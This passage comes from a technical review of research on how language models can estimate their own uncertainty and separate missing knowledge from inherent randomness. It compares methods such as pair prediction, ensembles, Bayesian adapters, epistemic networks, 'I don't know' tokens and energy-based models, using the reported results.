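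The researchers then sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the theorem's limit. Compared with ranking statements by probability or by agreement among samples, ranking them by this confidence left a similar or smaller share of false ones. Some confidences were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed statements scored 10,000 or more. The researchers therefore recommend treating any value far above or below 1 as a warning.

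In another test, a model learned to cross a simulated frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew where the ice was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, plain imitation would make it cross at random, but with the confidence check it rejected every route over the ice and walked around the lake.

### More than two answers

With two answers per question, we can find the average and variance of the true probabilities, but not their full distribution. For example, the earlier coins, which land on "yes" either 80% or 20% of the time, produce two yeses in two answers 34% of the time. So does a group in which 18% of questions always have the answer yes, 18% always have the answer no, and the other 64% are fair coins. Both groups also produce three yeses in three answers 26% of the time. They first differ at four answers, where the coins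 produce four yeses 20.6% of the time and the mixed group 22.0%.

Two answers are enough if chance is measured by variance, which averages 0.16 in both groups. They can't determine the average entropy, because it is 0.72 bits in the first group and 0.64 bits in the second.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues extend pair prediction to any number of answers, k. Their model predicts a mix of probabilities instead of a single one. The right mix is 50% every time for the fair coins, and half 0% and half 100% for the fixed facts. They call a model higher-order calibrated if, for every group of questions that it treats alike, the predicted mix matches the true one. They prove, without assumptions about the world, that such a model's estimate of chance equals the true average for the group. The rest of its uncertainty is ignorance. The guarantee can only cover the group, not any single question in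 it, because the model can't tell the questions apart.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines a weaker condition, under which a model that predicts mixes is calibrated if, among questions with the same predicted mix, the share of yeses equals the mix's average. A model that wrongly described every fair coin as a fixed fact would pass, because its predicted mix of half 0% and half 100% averages 50%. The condition can be checked with only one answer per question, so it can't verify the split between ignorance and chance.

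Training on k answers per question approximates higher-order calibration. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many answers per question. The number of questions required also grows with k, because the model has to learn how often each possible set of k answers occurs. There are only three such sets for two yes-or-no answers, but 66,795 for two birthdays. To get within a distance of 0.1 of the true distribution of these sets with 95% probability, a simple procedure in the paper needs about 1,000 questions per group for the yes-or-no answers and 9.3 million for the birthdays. Fewer may be enough, but this growth is why the method suits questions with few possible answers.

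The experiments by Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues used only images, including 10,000 small pictures each labelled by at least 50 people. Estimates of the uncertainty due to chance became more accurate as k rose, and raising k above two clearly helped. The pictures with the largest share of uncertainty due to ignorance mostly showed objects that were closely cropped or seen from odd angles, but that people could still identify easily. Those with the largest share due to chance were mostly poor-quality pictures on which people disagreed.

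### Whether text provides independent answers

Language models learn from text, which seldom provides two independent answers to the same question, and many repeated statements are copies. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) proves that if a developer duplicates a single answer to make a pair, the measured "ignorance" equals the total uncertainty, because the two answers always match. A fair coin then scores 0.25 for ignorance, the same as an unknown fact.

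Copying on the web would have a similar effect. Suppose a hundred pages reprint an article that mentions Lincoln as an example of a US president. Any two of these pages name the same president, so a model trained on them would learn that one mention of Lincoln makes another more likely. The model would then seem ignorant about presidents, even though it had only learned that articles get reprinted.

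A fact that the text states only once provides no pair. It seems reasonable to hope that a model could still learn from well-documented people that two sources normally give the same birthday, and apply this to obscure people. However, the guarantees assume that the paired questions come from the same distribution as the questions users ask.

Collecting pairs of answers on purpose is more practical. Johnson and colleagues suggest this for fine-tuning, where a developer could ask two people the same question separately. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues also suggest sampling a large model several times to train a smaller one. This produces as many independent answers as the developer wants, but the small model then learns what it doesn't know about the large model's answers, including the wrong ones. Developers can't get a second answer to some questions, such as how a particular patient's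 illness turned out.

### Comparing a small model with a large one

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) avoid paired data by using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. When a small model is unsure of the next token, they count its uncertainty as ignorance if the large model is confident and as chance if the large model is also unsure. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, but "Vänern is" could continue in many ways.

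They trained probes on the small model's activations to predict which case applied, so that the large model would not be needed later. The text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. To make the test harder, they used only tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, and balanced the preceding tokens. With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, a probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. Without retraining, the same probe scored 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums.

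The main test left out intermediate cases, in which the large model was neither nearly certain nor about as unsure as the small one. Including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to 75%. A larger problem is that the large model can be ignorant too. If neither model has seen an obscure birthday, both are unsure, and the method labels the uncertainty as chance. The probe might still classify a new birthday correctly if it has learned that dates of birth are usually knowable, but some of its training labels would wrongly mark birthdays as chance.

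### Showing a model its own answer

The same researchers tried a method that needs no training and no second model. They add one of the model's likely next tokens to a prompt, then put the result before a fresh copy of the prompt, as if it were a separate document. If the model becomes much more certain, it has probably copied the suggestion, which they take as a sign of ignorance. They repeat this for several likely tokens and use the lowest resulting entropy. The method resembles the peeking test, but the model has never trained on independent pairs.

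The idea worked in a small artificial experiment. A model learned from questions marked 0, which had fixed answers, and questions marked 1, whose answers were random each time. When it was then given a suggested answer, it adopted the answer, right or wrong, for fixed questions and ignored it for random ones.

Results on real text were modest. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the method had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's entropy alone. It failed on Pythia models, where the AUROC was 0.53 or 0.54. It also depended on the marker that separates the two documents, and removing the marker cut the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56 in one comparison. A model may copy earlier text for reasons other than ignorance, since documents often repeat themselves. Pair training removes this ambiguity by teaching the model that the first answer is an independent sample.

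### Do factual questions need the distinction?

Most users who worry about hallucination ask questions with one right answer, such as a person's birthday. Any variation in the model's answers to these questions must reflect ignorance, so separating out chance seems unnecessary.

Tomov and colleagues prove that this is largely correct. They measure ignorance as the mismatch between the model's distribution of answers and the true one. When there is one right answer, the mismatch equals −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, including the right one. With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.50 nats, for example, the right answer has a probability of at most 80%. Low entropy is weaker evidence, because the model may have settled on a wrong answer. How likely it is to mean low ignorance depends on how good the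 model is overall.

Problems arise when a system also receives other kinds of question. *Why Don't You Know?* compared 16 methods on 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one asked for any of several right answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and one was too vague to answer. The table shows how well three methods ranked acceptable replies above the rest, averaged over five models. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For the vague questions, only a request for clarification counted as acceptable.

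| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 methods did worse on average in the second and third columns, though a few improved slightly on the second kind of question for particular models. The models were about equally accurate on the first two kinds of question, so harder questions don't explain the drop between those two. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern.

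Questions with several right answers and vague questions distort uncertainty scores in opposite directions. When there are several right answers, the replies vary, so a correct one looks doubtful. When a question was vague, the models usually picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so the scores understated the uncertainty. *MAQA* (2024) also found that having several right answers harmed uncertainty scores more than ambiguity did. When an ambiguous question makes the answers vary, a program can rewrite it more clearly and sample new answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) treats a large drop in uncertainty after such a rewrite as a sign that the wording caused the variation.

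Tomov and colleagues report a more severe failure, in which existing methods were close to random on questions with several right answers. Part of the difference may come from how they define ignorance. They estimated the true distribution of answers from how often facts appear together in text. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, this gave Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. A model that gave Elsa 99% would count as far more ignorant than one that split its answers evenly, although both would always be right. This distinction doesn't matter to a user who wants any correct name.

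For many everyday questions, a system could probably avoid the problem by first checking from the wording whether there should be one answer, and using semantic entropy only if there should. This doesn't help when ignorance and chance occur together. Tomov and colleagues use the example of choosing a medication for type 2 diabetes, where several drugs are plausible but not equally likely to be prescribed. Suppose a model names metformin in six of ten replies and other drugs in the rest. That could match how doctors prescribe, or the model could be guessing. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's distribution of answers can tell these cases apart.

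## Architectures that represent uncertainty separately

The proof that no formula can separate ignorance from chance applies to a model with a single distribution over answers. A developer could instead build a model with several distributions, one for each hypothesis, or with an extra output reserved for uncertainty. Most such designs are still pure language models.

### Several hypotheses instead of one

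An ensemble is the simplest way to hold several hypotheses. The developer trains several copies of a model from different random starting points, and a program asks each copy the same question. The usual measure of ignorance is

ignorance = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes work by Malinin and Gales that measures ignorance in language models through this kind of disagreement. The table shows four yes-or-no questions, with half of the ensemble giving the first probability of "yes" and half the second.

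| Probability of "yes" | Total uncertainty | Chance | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 80% and 20% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The average is 50% in each of the first three rows, so a single model that gave this average would produce the same output for all three. The last row shows a limitation that repeated sampling shares. If the right answer is "no", every copy makes the same confident error and the measured ignorance is zero.

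The formula can also fail on facts that never appeared in the training data. Suppose every copy spreads its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates of an unknown birthday. The copies agree perfectly, so the formula counts all their uncertainty as chance. It would give the right result only if each copy put all its probability on a different date, but log loss favors spreading the probability. Real networks would disagree somewhat, but the amount of disagreement is not guaranteed to match their ignorance.

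Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues point out that the guarantee offered by Bayesian statistics holds only if the true process that produces the answers is among the hypotheses the model can represent, the calculation is feasible, and the amount of data grows without limit. They suggest instead checking ensembles and Bayesian models for higher-order calibration, which requires several independent answers to each question.

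### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

In Bayesian inference, every possible setting of the weights is a hypothesis. The final prediction is an average over all settings, in which each counts in proportion to how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the training data. Nobody can compute this average for a network with billions of weights. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the measure of ignorance in the formula above has no tractable estimator for models of this size.

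The Laplace approximation is a rough method that assumes the plausible settings of the weights follow a bell-shaped distribution centered on the trained values. Describing the distribution's shape takes one number for every pair of weights, or about 25 billion billion numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. That is too many, so practical methods treat only a small part of the network as uncertain.

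### Uncertain adapters

Developers often fine-tune a large model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen layer. A layer that maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 others has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 correction is the product of two thin matrices with only 65,536 numbers in total. A Bayesian adapter learns a distribution over these numbers instead of a single value for each. To answer a question, a program typically samples ten versions of the adapter, runs the model with each and averages the predictions.

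These adapters address the overconfidence that fine-tuning can cause. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Winogrande, a set of two-option common-sense questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76%, but also raised log loss from 1.66 to 2.61. A model that always gave each option 50% would have a loss of 0.69, so the tuned model must have been extremely confident in many of its errors.

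Variants differ in where they place the uncertainty. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) add about 420,000 parameters and use about 1.2 times the usual training resources. They report reducing calibration error by up to 84% in models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe an adapter that randomly switches off some components of the correction, which gives a spread of predictions similar to an ensemble's.

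Samplawski and colleagues found that most Bayesian adapters needed no more memory than an ordinary adapter, because the program ran the ten versions of each adapter one after another. But each version required a full pass through the model, so answers took much longer. The Laplace adapter needed far more memory as models grew.

A Bayesian adapter also represents only the uncertainty left by fine-tuning. The pretrained weights are identical in all ten versions, so if they encode a wrong birthday, all ten will probably output it.

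### A few directions among the weights

In October 2026, the science writer Roger Highfield described a new method for measuring how wrong an AI system might be. Highfield's article, *How Science Works* (2026), very probably refers to a paper published the same month by a co-author of his book *Virtual You*, Peter Coveney. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, shrink the Laplace cloud to a few directions, the ones in which moving the weights changes the training loss most sharply. The variance in each direction is

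variance = 1 / (βλ + 1/s²),

where λ is how sharply the loss curves in that direction, s² is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and β is the importance given to the data.

In the standard Bayesian version, β grows with the number of training examples. If λ and s² are both 1 and β equals the number of examples, the variance after 1,000 examples is 0.001. Edeling and Coveney remove the number of examples from β, so the variance in this example would be 0.5 with any amount of data.

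They tried both versions on a network with about a million weights that predicts concrete strength. With their scaling, three directions were enough for the network's 90% intervals to contain 90% of the held-out measurements. With the standard scaling, 50 directions covered only about 60%. However, they added directions until the intervals reached the target on those same measurements, so the 90% is not an independent test. A measure of ignorance also ought to shrink as the network sees more data, and with their scaling the variance no longer does so automatically.

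The only language model in the paper generates strings that represent molecules. It has 1.6 million weights and a vocabulary of 34 tokens. Edeling and Coveney sampled new weights from their distribution and counted how many of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules.

| Directions varied | Standard scaling | New scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8,692 | 8,692 |
| 1 | 8,709 | 6,863 |
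| 2 | 8,753 | 5,279 |
| 3 | 8,732 | 4,435 |

The standard scaling barely changed the output, and the new one damaged it. Edeling and Coveney describe this as a sensitivity study and leave fine-tuned language models to future work. The method might lead to better uncertainty estimates, but the experiment doesn't show that it can detect when a language model is wrong.

### A small network with a random input

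An epistemic neural network gets many hypotheses from one model by adding a small network called an epinet. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) explains how it works. The epinet receives the main model's final activations and a list of random numbers called the epistemic index. A fixed part of the epinet makes the output vary with the index, while another part learns to give useful predictions whatever the index is. Training should therefore cancel most of the variation on familiar inputs but leave some on unfamiliar ones.

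Each index acts like one member of an ensemble. According to *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025), if the output changes with the index, more data could resolve the uncertainty. The large model needs to process the input only once because a program can rerun just the epinet with new indices, which takes much less computation than ten full passes.

The evidence from language models mostly concerns choosing training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes an experiment in which an epistemic network (epinet) identified the examples for which a model's uncertainty was highest. Fine-tuning on those examples first gave the same performance with half the data. This is good evidence that the epinet's signal is related to missing knowledge, but it doesn't establish how well an epinet would flag an assistant's false answers.

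Small "draft" models offer another substitute for an ensemble. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) estimates a large model's epistemic uncertainty from how much the drafts disagree with one another and how much they differ from the large model. Disagreement among the drafts is not enough on its own, because drafts trained to imitate the same model could agree with one another and still differ from it.

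### A token for "I don't know"

Adding the words "I don't know" to ordinary training text doesn't teach a model when to abstain. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, get around this by adding a special token whose use depends on the model's own mistakes. Normally the training target puts 100% on the token that actually came next. Their method moves a share λ of the target to the new token:

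λ = ½ × (1 − p(right token) / p(most likely token)).

If the model assigns a probability of 10% to the right token and 40% to a wrong one, λ is 37.5%, and the target becomes 62.5% for the right token and 37.5% for "I don't know". If the right token is already the most likely, λ is zero and an extra penalty discourages the "I don't know" token. The training uses ordinary text and needs no labelled questions.

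They trained Mistral 7B on a billion tokens this way and compared it with other methods applied to the original model. The table shows the share of given answers that were correct, then the share of all questions answered correctly.

| Method | TriviaQA | PopQA (lesser-known facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, always answering | 52.0% / 52.0% | 35.5% / 35.5% |
| Token probability threshold | 70.4% / 41.1% | 64.6% / 20.6% |
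| P(True) | 58.8% / 47.5% | 40.3% / 29.0% |
| Agreement among samples | 68.5% / 52.5% | 68.7% / 20.4% |
| "I don't know" token | 72.5% / 52.0% | 78.1% / 20.5% |

Judging by the paper's figures, the trained model declined 28% of the TriviaQA questions with no net loss of correct answers. On PopQA it declined about 74% and lost more than two-fifths of the correct answers it would otherwise have given, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the losses as small. Still, its remaining answers were more reliable than those from any other method, and it didn't need repeated samples.

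Many errors remained after the training. In a sample of 200 wrong replies from the trained model, 68.5% repeated the original model's wrong answer. The method also failed in the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, which lost much of their ability to predict text.

λ measures how far the right token's probability falls below that of the most likely token, which is different from how uncertain the model is. If a model spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, each a single token, the right date would tie for most likely. λ would then be zero, and the penalty would push the model away from "I don't know" even though it was completely uncertain which date was right. Real models seldom spread their probability so evenly, which may be why the method works as well as it does.

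The token also doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from the ordinary unpredictability of text. When a sentence can continue in many ways, the actual next word is often not the one the model ranked highest, and training then raises the probability of "I don't know" even though the model isn't missing a fact. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may not suit every token and suggest applying it mainly to names and other factual words. When they tested summarising, they had to ignore the token because it was likely to appear somewhere in a long text, and the summaries were then only slightly worse than the original model's.

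The token's position also matters. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) fine-tunes models to write an "I don't know" token at the end of a reply, and finds that this works better overall than putting it at the start or using it in place of the answer. At the end, the model can base the decision on the answer it has written, which it can't do at the start. The reader also sees the doubtful answer along with the warning.

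### Confidence heads

A confidence head is an extra output, alongside the usual next-token output, that estimates the model's chance of being right. One example is P(IK), which Kadavath and colleagues trained to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. A confidence head is much like a probe, except that the developer can train the rest of the network with it, so that the activations carry more of the information the head needs.

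A head that predicts errors can't separate a model's ignorance from randomness in the outcome. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a method that trains a second model to predict the first one's error, and notes that the predicted error is an upper bound on ignorance. For example, a model that predicts "heads" for a fair coin toss will be wrong half the time, so a good error predictor will give a 50% chance of error, even though the model has nothing left to learn.

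In a single pass, evidential models output a distribution over possible probabilities instead of a single probability. The distribution can be narrow around 50% for a coin flip and wide for an unknown fact. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) adds this ability to already trained models. It reports better uncertainty estimates than other add-on methods, for both image classifiers and language models, with little delay and no loss of accuracy. But with one answer per training question, the data still can't show whether the width of the distribution is right.

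### Does low energy mean truth?

Energy-based models score candidate predictions instead of producing probabilities directly. The model takes a context and a candidate and returns one number, the energy, which is low when the two fit together. To make a prediction, it starts with a random candidate and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the energy. In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) built language models of this kind with up to 800 million parameters.

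Such a model could in principle score a whole answer without having to combine many token probabilities. In these experiments, though, the model scored only single-token predictions. Energy fell quickly for easy words such as "the" and "but" and stayed higher for words such as "fox" and "problem". Token entropy would show much the same pattern, and Gladstone and colleagues accept that ordinary language models can already express uncertainty through token probabilities. They see more to gain in images and video, where standard models have no such probabilities.

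Their main argument for energy is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Anyone can check a path through a maze by following it, even if they couldn't solve the maze. The argument is good when the question contains everything needed for the check, as with mazes and sums. But a model can't check whether someone's birthday is 15 June without already knowing the date.

Low energy for a factual claim means that the claim fits the training text. *NRGPT* (2025), which describes another energy-based language model, states that low-energy samples are those that resemble the training data. A misconception that appears often in the training text will therefore have low energy.

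Another difficulty with using energy to decide which questions to decline is that training does not require the energies of different questions to be on a common scale. If the energy of every candidate for one question rose by 100, the directions that lower the energy would stay the same, so the model would make the same predictions and have the same training loss. Energies can still rank candidates for the same question, and choosing the lowest-energy candidate of five improved the models' predictions of text by 10 to 14%.

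*Semantic Energy* (2025) complements semantic entropy with an energy score computed from a standard model's logits, so it needs no new architecture. It has a similar weakness, because adding a constant to all the logits changes the energy but not the probabilities used in the training loss. The score may still be informative if a network's logits happen to stay in a consistent range.

Gladstone and colleagues reported how well their models predicted text, not how often they answered correctly, because the models were too small to do well on many of the tests. In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 1.03 billion parameters and found that they predicted text better than ordinary models trained on the same amount of data. Their design assigns the energy to an internal state that the model refines before it writes a token, so the energy isn't a score for the answer.

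Energy-based transformers need extra computation in training and use, and developers have to train them from scratch because they can't convert an existing model. These models also perform worse when many different outputs are acceptable, at least in image generation. If the same is true of text, they would do worse on questions with several right answers.

### Keeping facts in a separate store

If a language model had to look up every fact in its own store, a failed lookup could serve as a warning. This is a proposal, not an established method, and how well it could work depends on the kind of store.

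A memory layer keeps a large table of learned entries inside the network. The table is part of the trained weights, so the model is still a pure language model. But the layer normally retrieves whichever entries match best, so it returns something even for an unfamiliar name. A poor best match would have to serve as the sign of uncertainty, and a familiar name with a missing fact might still match well.

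An external database can return nothing, which is a much clearer signal. But a model that consults one is no longer a pure language model, and it has some of the problems of retrieval, such as false entries and deciding when to look something up. It must also avoid guessing from its weights when a lookup fails.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system, "Scientist AI", which would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it or imitating people. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty explicitly. If several theories explained the data about equally well but gave different answers, the system should be unsure.

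This approach responds to the objection that token probabilities describe text and not the world. A system that looked for explanations could treat the fact that people often write a claim as an observation to explain. They might write it because it is true or because it is a popular misconception.

The paper is a research plan and has no measurements to compare with those of the other designs. Its central step is to weigh all the theories that fit the data. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate it. How trustworthy the system's confidence would be depends on how good the approximation is and on whether the theories the system considers include a true one.

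### Could a standard model do as well?

Sceptics can reply that a standard model already contains most of the useful information, and that a simple correction, further training or a probe would extract it with fewer resources. Samplawski and colleagues tested part of this reply directly by comparing several kinds of Bayesian adapter with an ordinary adapter whose probabilities they corrected with a single temperature. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

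On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the single temperature was competitive with two leading Bayesian methods at every model size. On Winogrande, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than an uncorrected adapter with little training data, but the difference disappeared as the data grew. The researchers conclude that a developer who mainly wants calibrated answers would probably do better to collect some labelled questions and fit a temperature.

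Bayesian adapters did have advantages in other tests. When the researchers added heavy noise to medical images, most Bayesian methods became much less certain about the questions they got wrong, while ordinary adapters stayed confident. The temperature correction was also competitive in this test. Bayesian adapters helped most clearly when a model had to choose which examples people should label next. Several of the researchers had developed ScalaBL, one of the best methods in that test, but they also reported results that favoured the temperature correction.

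There is stronger evidence that the "I don't know" token outperforms methods that need fewer resources. It gave more reliable answers than agreement among samples on all five sets of factual questions, with about the same number of correct answers. On three of the five sets, however, the improvement was less than 2 percentage points. The agreement method also used a fixed rule, answering whenever more than half of the samples agreed, and a threshold chosen for each set might have narrowed the gap.

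Grünefeld and colleagues measured uncertainty in five standard models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, without adding any new parts to them. They tracked three measures as the models reasoned about problems. Two came from token probabilities. The third estimated the model's ignorance from how strongly a small change in the weights would alter a token's probability, which needs no ensemble but does need an extra backward pass for each token. A simple classifier then used the shape of each measure's curve over the course of the reasoning, such as how steeply uncertainty fell, to predict whether the final answer would be right.

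On GSM8K, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.78, compared with 0.70 for an earlier method that analysed the model's internal computation. On logic puzzles, it ranged from 0.52, which is close to chance, to 0.80. The estimate of ignorance, the part of the method closest to Bayesian theory, was slightly less useful by itself than the two simpler measures.

Results from separate papers can't show how methods that weren't tested together compare. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the published gains of TruthRL, a method that rewards correct answers, abstentions and errors differently, are not a benchmark for another method because they came from different data, training settings and ways of marking answers. Neither the test of Bayesian adapters nor the test of the "I don't know" token included a probe on the standard model's activations,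 which would be one of the alternatives needing the least compute.
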